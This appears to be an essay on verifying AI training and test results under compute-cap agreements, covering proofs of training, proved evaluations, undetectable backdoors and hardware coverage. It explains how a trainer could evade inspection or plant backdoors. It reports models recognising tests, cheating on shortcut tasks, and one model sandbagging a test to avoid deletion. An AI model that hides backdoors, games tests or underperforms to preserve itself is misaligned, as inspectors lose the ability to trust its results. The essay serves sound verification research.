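*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any protocol a trainer can use to convince an inspector of which data produced a set of weights. In one of the paper's methods, the trainer commits to its random seed in advance, so it can't pick a convenient shuffling of the data afterwards. Another method uses the fact that a model briefly does best on text it has just seen. For example, a snapshot taken after step 500 should do unusually well on the documents from step 500.

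Such a test can confirm that the trainer used the declared data, but not that it used nothing else. Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the test with their own method in *Training Witnesses* and found that it could not reliably detect added data. Checking compliance with an agreement that bans certain data requires detecting such additions.

Cryptographers were meanwhile working on proofs of the whole process. Sanjam Garg and colleagues formulated the zero-knowledge proof of training in 2023 and measured which parts cost most, as Allen and colleagues recount, but only for very small models. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presented Kaizen, which lets a trainer carry on for as many steps as it likes without fixing the number in advance. Kaizen needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image classifier, according to Liang and colleagues. At that rate,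 100,000 steps would take almost three years. (Liang and colleagues' own zkLLMPoT has "proof of training" in its title, but it proves a result that the finished model achieves and not how the training went.)

These proofs hide the data and the weights, but usually not the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the checker has to contain this procedure, which is often a trade secret.

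VeriLoRA, from 2026, was the first system to handle language models of useful size. It covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a finished model with little compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. VeriLoRA proves the forward pass, backward pass and update for one batch, on models with up to 13 billion weights. Its developers reported that proving a step took two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran it on a model with 7 billion weights, proving took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as the step, and this ratio grew with the length of the text.

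Baker and colleagues estimate that training a model and proving the complete run would cost about 500,000 times as much as training alone. A $100 million run would then cost about $50 trillion.

### Committing first and proving later

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that such estimates reflect one way of building proofs and not a basic limit. They propose that the trainer should commit to everything as it goes and prove only what the inspector later picks at random. Their design covers pre-training, the first and longest phase, in which a language model learns to predict text. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. The protocol runs as follows:

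1. Before training, the trainer commits to the initial weights, the dataset and a specification of one training step. The specification lists every operation, the number format, the order in which the chips add numbers, and the seed that shuffles the data. The inspector sees only its hash.
2. The inspector picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer proves one complete step on them. This "genesis proof" ties the specification to a real computation.
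3. During training, the chips compute six Merkle roots per layer at every step, for the layer's input, its output and four tables in between. The trainer publishes them in a chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. Network taps separately record hashes of the data passing between servers.
4. The inspector committed to a secret random seed before the run began. After the chain is complete and the inspector has signed its last entry, the inspector reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and table entries to check.
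5. For each of these steps, the trainer reloads the weights, reruns the step on its own chips and gives the values to a zkVM. The zkVM proves that the values match the published roots and that the sampled arithmetic is right.

As with sampled replies, the trainer has to commit before it knows what the inspector will check. The inspector, in turn, can't change the seed to look for particular secrets.

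Most of the saving comes from step 5, where the zkVM only checks values that ordinary AI chips have already calculated. Rerunning the training step in the zkVM would be far too slow. The specification is a private input, so the recipe stays secret as well, although the inspector would learn the length of the run, the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

The checks apply to the floating-point numbers the chips actually used. A floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two. For example, 6.5 is 13 × 2⁻¹ and 0.75 is 3 × 2⁻². To check their product, the zkVM multiplies the whole numbers and adds the exponents, which gives 39 × 2⁻³, or 4.875. Further equations confirm that the chip rounded the result by the standard rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiplication and addition would take about 90 equations. They handle the nonlinear functions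 with lookup tables, which can list every possible input because a 16-bit number has only 65,536 values.

Rounding also rules out Freivalds' shortcut for checking a matrix product. The two sides of its equation are rounded at different points, so even a correct product usually fails the check. The zkVM instead recalculates randomly chosen entries of the product, by default 4,605 from each table. Theorists have begun to design versions of sumcheck that tolerate small errors, including in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a method of this kind could let the largest part of the proof take 10 to 100 times less computation.

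Storing the weights is difficult. One copy takes 810 gigabytes, and the cost estimate covers storing copies from only the last 100 steps, or 81 terabytes. But the inspector reveals the seed only at the end, so the trainer would have to keep the weights from every step, which comes to 81 petabytes for 100,000 steps. The trainer could instead save occasional checkpoints, but would then have to recreate the missing steps exactly. Another option is to divide the run into windows and finish auditing each one before the trainer deletes its data.

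### A compute cap inside the proof

The trainer can also commit to limits before the run, such as a maximum number of operations. Every step proof then carries a running total, which the zkVM updates by the rule

F(t) = F(t − 1) + (operations in step t), with F(t) ≤ the committed cap

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If these were spread evenly over 100,000 steps, each step would take 3.8 × 10²⁰. Under a cap of 10²⁵ operations, the trainer could produce valid proofs up to step 26,315 and none after that. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models with "systemic risk", and relies on companies to report their own totals.

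The counter doesn't stop the chips, so a trainer could continue past the cap without producing proofs, and the inspector would have to detect this some other way. The counter also adds up what each step should take under the specification, so it is only as accurate as the evidence that the steps followed the specification.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider three ways to use more compute than declared:

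- A larger model: wider tables of weights would not fit the shape in the specification, so the first opened weight would expose them. Extra layers would make the gradients disagree with the declared model.
- More data: if the trainer uses α times as much data as it committed to, a share 1 − 1/α of the steps contains undeclared examples. The inspector misses them all in Q random checks with probability α⁻Q.
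- More steps: the network taps would count more rounds of communication than the published chain contains.

If a developer uses too much data, two checks are enough to catch a tenfold excess with 99 per cent probability, seven to catch a doubling and 49 to catch an excess of 10 per cent. By the same formula, catching an excess of 1 per cent would take 463. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute cap this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000, which is trivial next to the cost of the run. This is the most convincing part of their proposal, because a cheat who wants a much stronger model has to break the rule on a large scale.

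### A design that nobody has built

The estimated cost for a $100 million run is as follows:

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Measurements on a model with 7 billion weights, on eight chips |
| Computing Merkle roots | $0.5–1.5 million | Target for code that still needs optimising |
| Answering the inspector's challenges | $0.3 million | Calculation from assumed proving speeds |
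| Storing weights for 100 steps | Under $0.1 million | Calculation |

This brings the total overhead to roughly 2 to 10 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, and think special verification chips would take six to ten years. Both the overhead and the timetable are estimates for a design nobody has built yet, and Xia and colleagues still list committing first and proving later as an open problem. They also mention an existing system for fine-tuning that commits to intermediate values and reruns samples on trusted hardware. It slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent.

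Making training repeatable adds the most overhead. A trainer can force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, but they then spend time waiting for one another. This slowed training by a measured 1.6 per cent with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent with 8,192 tokens, so longer texts could push the total overhead above 10 per cent. Many large runs also split single matrix multiplications among the chips in a server. With current software, making these split multiplications repeatable reduces the bandwidth between the chips by 64 to 89 per cent, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom software to avoid most of the loss.

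Of thirteen open problems, they call three critical:

- Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, even for a model with a million weights. Kaizen and VeriLoRA did it only after converting to whole numbers. The three call this the riskiest step, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.
- The backward pass through attention is 23 to 82 per cent slower when it has to be repeatable. They want to bring this below 5 per cent.
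- The data on the network have no stable, documented format, so nobody can yet match what a tap records to the tables that the trainer committed to.

Chips also make random mistakes. At the error rates that large operators have reported, a run of this size would contain about 100 to 1,000 of them. With 120 errors in 100,000 steps, a sample of 1,000 steps has a 70 per cent chance of including at least one. An honest trainer who reran that step would get different values from those it had committed to and could not produce the proof. The inspector would have to excuse a few failures, and a cheat could then pass off deliberate changes as accidents.

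The design doesn't yet cover three common settings. A mixture-of-experts model selects which part will process each token as it runs, so the trainer can't list the operations in advance and would have to commit to those choices at every step. In reinforcement learning, the proof would also have to cover how the model generated its own training text and how the trainer scored it. When a run is spread over several data centres, different parties may control the links between them, and somebody would have to combine their records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say all three could be added without a redesign. But DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick are mixtures of experts, so an agreement that left out such models would miss much of what it was meant to control.

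### What random checks can miss

The chance of missing every false entry in a table follows the same formula as for sampled replies: (1 − f)ᵏ, where f is the false share and k is the number of checks. In the Llama example, one table has 2,048 × 16,384 entries, or about 33.6 million. With the default of 4,605 checks, the results are:

| Share of false entries | Number of false entries | Chance of missing them all |
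|---|---|---|
| 1% | 336,000 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.1% | 33,600 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 3,360 | 63% |
| A single entry | 1 | 99.99% |

The figure in the first row, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues emphasise, is correct. To get the same assurance for 0.01 per cent, the inspector would need about 460,000 checks per table, and the proof would take roughly a hundred times as much computation.

All of these figures assume that the inspector has already picked the right step, so the odds of picking it matter more. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 misses them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. But proving one full step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000, so proving 1,000 would cost about $14 million. The $0.3 million in the cost table pays for only ten full steps and 10,600 narrower checks. Ten full steps would miss the same cheating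 90 per cent of the time, unless one of the narrower checks covered a false operation. The inspector therefore can't get the strong guarantee at the low cost, except when checking compute caps, where cheating leaves clearer traces.

A deviation in 0.01 per cent of the entries hardly matters for a compute cap. Extra arithmetic on that scale would change the total by 0.01 per cent, while the proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand.

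A single false step is more dangerous. Suppose a state secretly trains a model with ten times the permitted compute. It then trains a model of the same shape in a declared run within the cap and, at one step, claims that the update turned the current weights into the secret ones. Every other step follows the specification. A sample of 1,000 steps out of 100,000 would include the false one only 1 per cent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge these odds for a single bad step, and describe their method as good enough for detection but short of cryptographic certainty. The network taps might still record the secret weights arriving.

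One possible remedy is to check at every step that the weights have moved only slightly. An ordinary update changes each weight very little, while the switch would change nearly all of them much more. Opening a hundred random weights before and after each step would expose the switch, and by the design's own figures this would take the 1,024 chips about a minute for the whole run. The cheater would then have to spread the switch over many steps, which random sampling catches much more easily.

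Re-execution can catch smaller changes within a step. If training is exactly repeatable, an inspector can rerun a whole step and compare the Merkle roots, which will differ if even one of 33.6 million numbers is wrong. But as with inference, the rerun needs a sealed computer that both sides trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning random samples on isolated machines first, then switching to zero-knowledge proofs "if and when they mature".

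Liu and Sharma have built a system of this general kind. It reruns about 1 per cent of the training steps and records a short fingerprint of the weights at every step. On a model with 2 billion weights, it made training at most 19 per cent slower and used at most 11 per cent more memory. The checking program runs on the trainer's own machines, and in the fast version its only protection is disguised code that Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't copy or alter. That assumption may be reasonable for their purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but a government with a large intelligence service could probably defeat the protection.

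Even a small change to the training data can matter. A trainer can poison a model by adding documents that teach it some hidden behaviour, and research cited by Liu and Sharma found that the number of documents needed hardly grows with the size of the model. In Liu and Sharma's tests, their system caught nearly all substitutions large enough to be effective, but they spread the false data evenly over the run. If 300 documents are enough and each falls in a different step, rerunning 1 per cent of the steps misses them all about 5 per cent of the time. If the trainer packs them into ten steps, the chance of missing them all rises to about 90 per cent, though the poisoning might not work as well.

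A trainer that plans ahead could avoid even that risk by putting the 300 documents into the dataset before committing to it. Every step would then follow the declared procedure exactly.

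## Proving what a model does, and whether the rule is the right one

Even a perfect proof of training would not expose the poisoned model in the last example, because it shows how the weights were produced, not how the model behaves. An inspector who cares about behaviour needs a claim about the finished model, such as that it reached a certain score on chosen test questions, behaves in a certain way for every input within some range, or contains no hidden behaviour at all.

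Proofs of a language model's test scores are becoming practical, but proofs that cover a whole range of inputs work only for very small networks. Nobody can prove that a large model has no hidden behaviour, and there are mathematical reasons to think that testing will never rule it out.

### A score on questions chosen afterwards

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs of inference to make a model's test scores verifiable. The system proves the model's answer to every question in a test, includes the same hash of the weights in every proof, and bundles the proofs so that anyone can mark the answers. If a user later suspects that the company is serving a different model, the company can prove that the disputed reply came from weights with the same hash.

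The system could handle almost any kind of model, but it was slow. One output from a toy language model with 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds to prove, and the prover needed a 219-gigabyte file. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would take about a month.

A bundle also exposes every answer, and a rival could use those answers to train a copy of the model. The company can avoid this by marking the answers in private and revealing only the total, with a further proof that the total is correct. But a total can mislead, and South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where good overall accuracy can hide much better results for white and male faces than for others.

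A company that knows the questions in advance can train its model on them. zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, prevents this by making the trainer commit to the weights first:

1. The inspector chooses a scoring method and a range of acceptable scores. The trainer turns the scoring method and the model's design into public equations.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
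3. The inspector chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on the texts and commits to the score and to the output of every layer.
5. The trainer proves the calculation with sumcheck and lookups, as in a proof of inference.
6. The inspector checks that the layers fit together and that the calculation started from the texts it sent. It accepts if the score is in the agreed range.

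The inspector also recalculates the lookup tables, since a trainer who could supply its own tables could change the functions inside the model.

The standard score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token. If the model gives the correct token probability p, the loss is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text lowered the average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 27 to 37 per cent.

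The inspector can choose other scores, such as how reliably the model refuses harmful requests. A very low loss on a particular text suggests that the model has memorised it, which could help enforce a ban on certain training data. It would not prove memorisation, because some texts are easy to predict.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The length of the original training run doesn't affect these times, because the proof covers only the finished model. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but has to be done only once.

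However, Liang and colleagues got these times by adding up separate measurements, not by timing complete proofs. The prototype ran each type of operation separately on one A100 GPU, using artificial numbers in tables of the right size and a text length of 512 tokens. For the largest model, they partly estimated the times from measurements at other sizes. At the rate they measured, committing to a frontier model with 400 billion weights would take about 15 hours, compared with 39 minutes for FlashProve.

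FlashProve could prove scores on multiple-choice tests, which need only one certified token per question. At its batch speed, a test of 10,000 questions would take about a day on one H100. Proving these scores is therefore already practical, at least for short questions and the integer version of a model.

Results on other tests are much harder to prove. In HumanEval, for example, a model writes short programs. The company would have to prove the computation behind every token, and if it wanted to keep the programs secret, it would also have to prove that it had run them correctly. Many safety tests now involve giving an AI agent a long task and observing how it responds to warnings and obstacles. A proof of the result would have to cover everything the agent's tools returned.

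Both sides also learn something from each test. The trainer sees the questions and could train the next version on them, so the inspector needs new questions for every new commitment. The inspector chooses the questions and sees the scores, so with enough tests it could learn a lot about the model. An agreement would probably have to limit the number of tests.

### A guarantee for every nearby input

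A test of 10,000 questions shows how a model handles those questions, but a guarantee can also cover inputs that nobody has tried. The most studied guarantee of this kind is local robustness, which means that a network gives every input within a small distance ε of a given input x₀ the same label as x₀. For a picture, this could mean that no combination of slight changes in pixel brightness would make the network mistake a 3 for an 8.

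Nobody can try every such input, so a method called CROWN calculates limits on the network's output. Suppose a neuron computes z = 2x₁ − x₂, and both inputs can be anywhere from 0 to 2. Then z lies between −2 and 4. The neuron outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. On this interval, its output is never above the straight line ⅔(z + 2), which rises from 0 at z = −2 to 4 at z = 4, so the output is at most 4. If the correct label's score exceeds its rival's by 5 minus the neuron's output, the margin is always at least 1, and the guarantee holds. For a larger network, CROWN bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines in this way and combines the lines layer by layer.

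*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves such guarantees without revealing the weights. The prover finds the lines with ordinary software, so the proof only has to show that they are valid. For the S-shaped functions that some networks use, PANDA compares the line with the curve at four points: the two ends of the interval and the two places where the curve is parallel to the line. This is enough because the gap between a line and a smooth curve is always smallest at one of those points.

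The largest network Zhong and colleagues tested has 2.9 million weights and recognises handwritten digits. A proof for one image took about four to six minutes on a single processor core, and checking it took 10 to 14 seconds. They timed a version without the masking that provides zero knowledge, but they expect the masking to add only a small constant factor. FairProof, an earlier system, could handle only about 100 weights.

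The guarantee applies to the integer version of the network. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of rounding but did not prove a limit on it. Azkaban, another system from 2026, accounts for rounding, but its proofs are slower and larger. CROWN also fails to confirm some true guarantees, so an inspector shouldn't treat a failure as evidence of a violation.

These methods are far from working on frontier models. Proving time grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so doubling the width of a network multiplies the time by eight. Llama 4 Maverick has more than 100,000 times as many weights as PANDA's largest network.

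It is also unclear how to state the guarantee an inspector would want. A guarantee that no request, in any language, produces instructions for a biological weapon would have to cover more than small changes to one input. For now, certificates like PANDA's might suit a small filter that screens requests before they reach a larger model.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how well a trainer can hide one. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company could secretly build the model so that changing a few of the least significant digits of the requested amount guarantees approval, and then sell this service to applicants.

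The general method uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The company adds a signature check to a finished model, which then treats the least noticeable digits of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is invalid, as it will be for practically every ordinary input, the model gives its original answer. If it is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants.

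Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the original model and the altered one differ would amount to forging a signature, even for someone who has already seen other working triggers. The two models therefore get the same score on any test an inspector could devise. If the altered model scores 71, a proof of that score is valid despite the backdoor.

An engineer who could read the weights might notice the signature check, but an inspector who relies on zero-knowledge proofs can only see how the model answers. The secrecy that makes the inspection acceptable to the prover therefore also allows this method to work, whatever the model.

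Access to the weights would not always help either. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used to start the procedure. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain problems involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and does not cover the training of large language models.

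Removing an undetected backdoor is also hard. The bank could train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can behave differently when tested even if nobody has planted a backdoor. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11 per cent for its predecessor.

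UK AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour, but the effect varies between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task that offered an obvious shortcut. The rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 and 53 per cent). This was a quick experiment on a single task, and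 peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test changed its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed them substantially in the other direction. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line named what the benchmark measured.

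A proved score can therefore be too high or too low. If an agreement bans models with certain dangerous skills, the most worrying case is a model that deliberately does badly. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though it had not been told to preserve itself. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, expects such concealment to become harder to detect as models become more capable.

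zkLLMPoT cannot prevent this. Committing first stops the trainer from adapting the weights to the questions, but a model that recognises a test adapts its answers as it runs. The proof then correctly shows that the committed model produced the misleading answers.

Testing models on real requests would help. An inspector who already samples a provider's committed replies could also ask for a proof of how the model scored on them. The model would have generated these replies in ordinary use, before anyone selected them for a test. But this would test the model only on what users asked, and few will have asked for help with a biological weapon.

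### What controlling the training would add

If tests can't rule out a backdoor, the inspector could try to stop the trainer from inserting one. A proof of training would prevent the trainer from adding a signature check to the finished weights, provided the declared procedure didn't add one itself. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because a trainer can insert their subtler backdoors by manipulating those numbers alone. In the design from the previous section, the trainer commits to its own starting weights and seed, so it could still insert a backdoor this way.

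A simple way to close this gap is for the trainer and the inspector to generate the seed together. The trainer commits to a secret random number, the inspector then announces another, and the seed is the sum of the two, which neither side can control. The inspector doesn't learn the seed because the trainer never reveals its number, but a zero-knowledge proof can still show that the starting weights came from that seed.

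The trainer could still put a backdoor into the training data, but such backdoors are harder to hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies backdoors that reach the model only through the labels on its training examples. A training procedure that installs such a backdoor has used those examples to learn the rule for recognising triggers. Anyone with the same number of labelled examples can therefore rerun the procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, as a signature check would be, the training won't install the backdoor.

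Kaneko tested backdoors in four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. When the trigger rule depended on a single secret position in the text, the backdoor's reliability and an outsider's ability to reconstruct the rule improved at the same rate. When the rule was a hard cryptographic problem, neither the backdoor nor the reconstruction did better than chance.

This is encouraging, but it does not mean that an inspector could find the backdoor. Kaneko's defender can read the weights, already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and only has to reconstruct it. An inspector under an agreement would normally have neither the weights nor the examples, and would first have to discover whether a backdoor exists.

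So a proof of training could rule out the best-hidden backdoors and leave those that an investigator with enough access could in principle reconstruct. This would narrow the gap considerably if anyone could produce such a proof for a frontier model. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the approach works best when the training procedure is standard and the trainer only supplies computing power. AI companies design their own procedures and choose their own data, so the inspector would still have to ask whether the declared procedure was safe.

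### Writing down a compute cap

Even a rule that has nothing to do with behaviour can be hard to state. Take the rule "no model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations". A checker needs an exact statement about the committed weights, W. A first attempt might be:

*There are starting weights, data and a program that produce W in at most 10²⁶ operations.*

This is true of every model, because the company can take W itself as the starting weights and run a program that does nothing. That program uses no operations, so even a valid proof of the statement would be worthless.

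A better statement has to account for where the starting weights came from. Let C(W) be the total number of operations charged to a model:

C(W) = C(W₀) + U + G, with C(W) ≤ 10²⁶

Here C(W₀) is the total already counted against the starting weights, which is zero if they are random. U is the number of operations used to adjust the weights, and G is the number used to generate text for the model to learn from. Negotiators would have to decide whether to include each of these terms.

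Consider an invented company that starts from an open model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. It trains the model on another 20 trillion tokens, half of which a second model of the same size has written. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and learns from the best 2 trillion. At two operations per weight for each token generated and six for each token learned from, the totals are:

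| Part of the work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Original training of the open model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Further training on 20 trillion tokens | 4.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning: adjusting the weights | 0.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 10.8 × 10²⁵ |

The total is 8 per cent over the cap. But if the rule leaves out the starting weights, the synthetic data or the reinforcement learning, the company complies. Each version of the rule fits the original sentence.

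Leaving out the compute used to train the starting weights would make the cap almost meaningless, because a company could split a run of 10²⁷ operations into ten runs of 10²⁶, each starting where the last one stopped. Including that compute requires a separate proof for every starting model. Open models from companies outside the agreement won't have one, so the parties would have to accept published estimates or forbid those models.

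Synthetic data is harder to account for. The table includes the compute used to write the text but not the compute used to train the model that wrote it. A small model can acquire many of a larger model's abilities by learning from its output, so there is a case for counting the larger model's training too, which would bring the total to 14.6 × 10²⁵. But web text already includes pages written by unknown AI models, and nobody could calculate their share.

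In reinforcement learning, generating a model's attempts at a task takes more computation than learning from them, so a rule that counts only the computation used to update the weights would miss most of the total. The rule also has to define when a model is finished. Otherwise, a company could prove that its model met the cap before reinforcement learning and then serve the version produced afterwards. Applying the cap to the total computation used to produce the weights the company serves would prevent this.

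A machine verifier instructed to enforce the cap would have to settle such questions case by case, and the two governments might never learn how it did so. With a formal statement, negotiators have to settle them in advance, in a text both sides can read. This is an advantage of proofs, but it also makes them less flexible. If a company finds a loophole, the checker will keep accepting its proofs until the parties agree on a new statement.

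Even a statement without loopholes might not serve its purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that limits on operations or test scores may not fully capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities, and that checking this requires a separate analysis. They also doubt that any fixed limit on computing can prevent dangerous models indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given ability every year, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations four years from now would match one trained with 1.6 × 10²⁷ today. Baker and colleagues suggest cautious thresholds that the parties review periodically.

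South and colleagues similarly write that a proved evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An inspector can be certain that a model scored below 80 on a test of dangerous skills without knowing whether 80 was the right limit or whether the test measured the right skills.

The inequality C(W) ≤ 10²⁶ also concerns only one committed set of weights, whereas "no model" covers any model that the company never declares.

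## Showing that nothing was left undeclared

To check a rule that covers every model, an inspector needs evidence about computation that the prover never declared. No proof can supply this on its own:

1. A proof establishes a claim about committed data, such as weights, prompts or the record of a training run.
2. A prover can run a computation without committing to anything about it.
3. Therefore a proof about committed data can't show that the prover ran nothing else.

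Two companies could declare identical work even if one switches off its spare chips and the other uses them to train a secret model. Both can send the same commitments and proofs, so no checker could accept one and reject the other.

To prove that its chips ran only the jobs it declared, a company would need a record of everything the chips did. A company that supplied this record itself could leave jobs out, so the record has to come from something physical that the company doesn't control, such as a sealed meter. The company could then use cryptography to prove that its declared jobs add up to the meter's total without revealing the jobs.

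Coverage is the degree to which declared and proved computations account for everything the prover ran. Measuring it brings back the need to trust hardware, which proofs of inference and training had largely removed. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence and think that a full version of any one of them could verify compliance:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own signed records | Depends on the chip's suppliers |
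| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check it |

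They expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until research has advanced substantially. The other three layers need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

The on-chip layer relies on attestation, the signed statements from chips discussed earlier. A rival state has good reason not to trust the manufacturer's assurances about these statements, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes them as probably insufficient on their own when an adversary controls the data centre. Examining a chip would not settle whether it can be trusted, because researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate processor in a tamper-proof case that could support claims that a chip did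 *not* perform certain operations, but says the idea still needs research and development.

### What an 8 per cent gap allows

Consider an invented site with 10,000 AI chips, which an inspector audits over 90 days. It has 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose proofs account for 92 per cent of them. The other 1.73 million might have gone on repairs and idle time, or on a secret training run. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the remainder allows

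1.73 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

This equals 800 chips training in secret for the whole 90 days. That much compute is a quarter of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so the site would need about a year to exceed such a cap. But it is already two and a half times the cap in Scher's draft treaty and three-quarters of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The gaps also add up across sites, if the prover can combine the work:

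| Where hidden work could run | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|
| One site with 92% coverage | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Five such sites | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Ten such sites | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| One undeclared site of the same size | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

The inspector would need about 97 per cent coverage at each of the ten sites to keep their total below 10²⁵. The undeclared site would reach the threshold in 29 days, however good the proofs were at the other sites.

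The figure of 92 per cent is also uncertain, because a proof establishes which operations the prover carried out but not how long its chips took. If the declared work ran 10 per cent faster than the prover said, it filled only 84 per cent of the time, and the remainder doubles to about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Hidden work might also run faster. The draft treaty's figures for the H100 imply about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would raise the original remainder to about 6 × 10²⁴. An inspector therefore has to assume the fastest rates the chips can reach, unless physical measurements rule them out.

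### Power meters

An analog sensor measures a physical signal, such as the current in a chip's supply cable. The inspector can own the sensor and fit it outside the chip, so the readings never pass through the prover's electronics. The inspector then only has to trust that nobody has tampered with the sensor or bypassed the cable, while the prover has to trust that the readings are too coarse to reveal its secrets.

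Every operation takes energy, but the amount varies too much for an electricity meter to be a good check on total computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found this in tests on Nvidia's A100 chip. The number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and the values of the data changed it by a further factor of 1.9. A prover can therefore save energy on its declared work and use it for hidden work, while its total energy use remains consistent with what it declared.

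They measure hidden work as a share, β, of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. If the declared work takes up a share h of that capacity, then

β ≤ the smaller of h(r₁ − r₀)/r + b and (1 − h)γ

The first expression is the amount of hidden work that the saved energy could power, where r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, r is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second expression is the amount of hidden work that fits in the remaining time, where γ is how much faster the hidden work can run in a smaller number format.

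For declared work in a 16-bit format, the measured values were r₁ = 2.19, r₀ = 1.10 and r = 0.51 picojoules, with b about 0.26 and γ = 2. The worst case is h = 0.42, where both expressions equal 1.16. The meter then can't rule out that the chip did more hidden work than it could have done in its declared format over the entire period.

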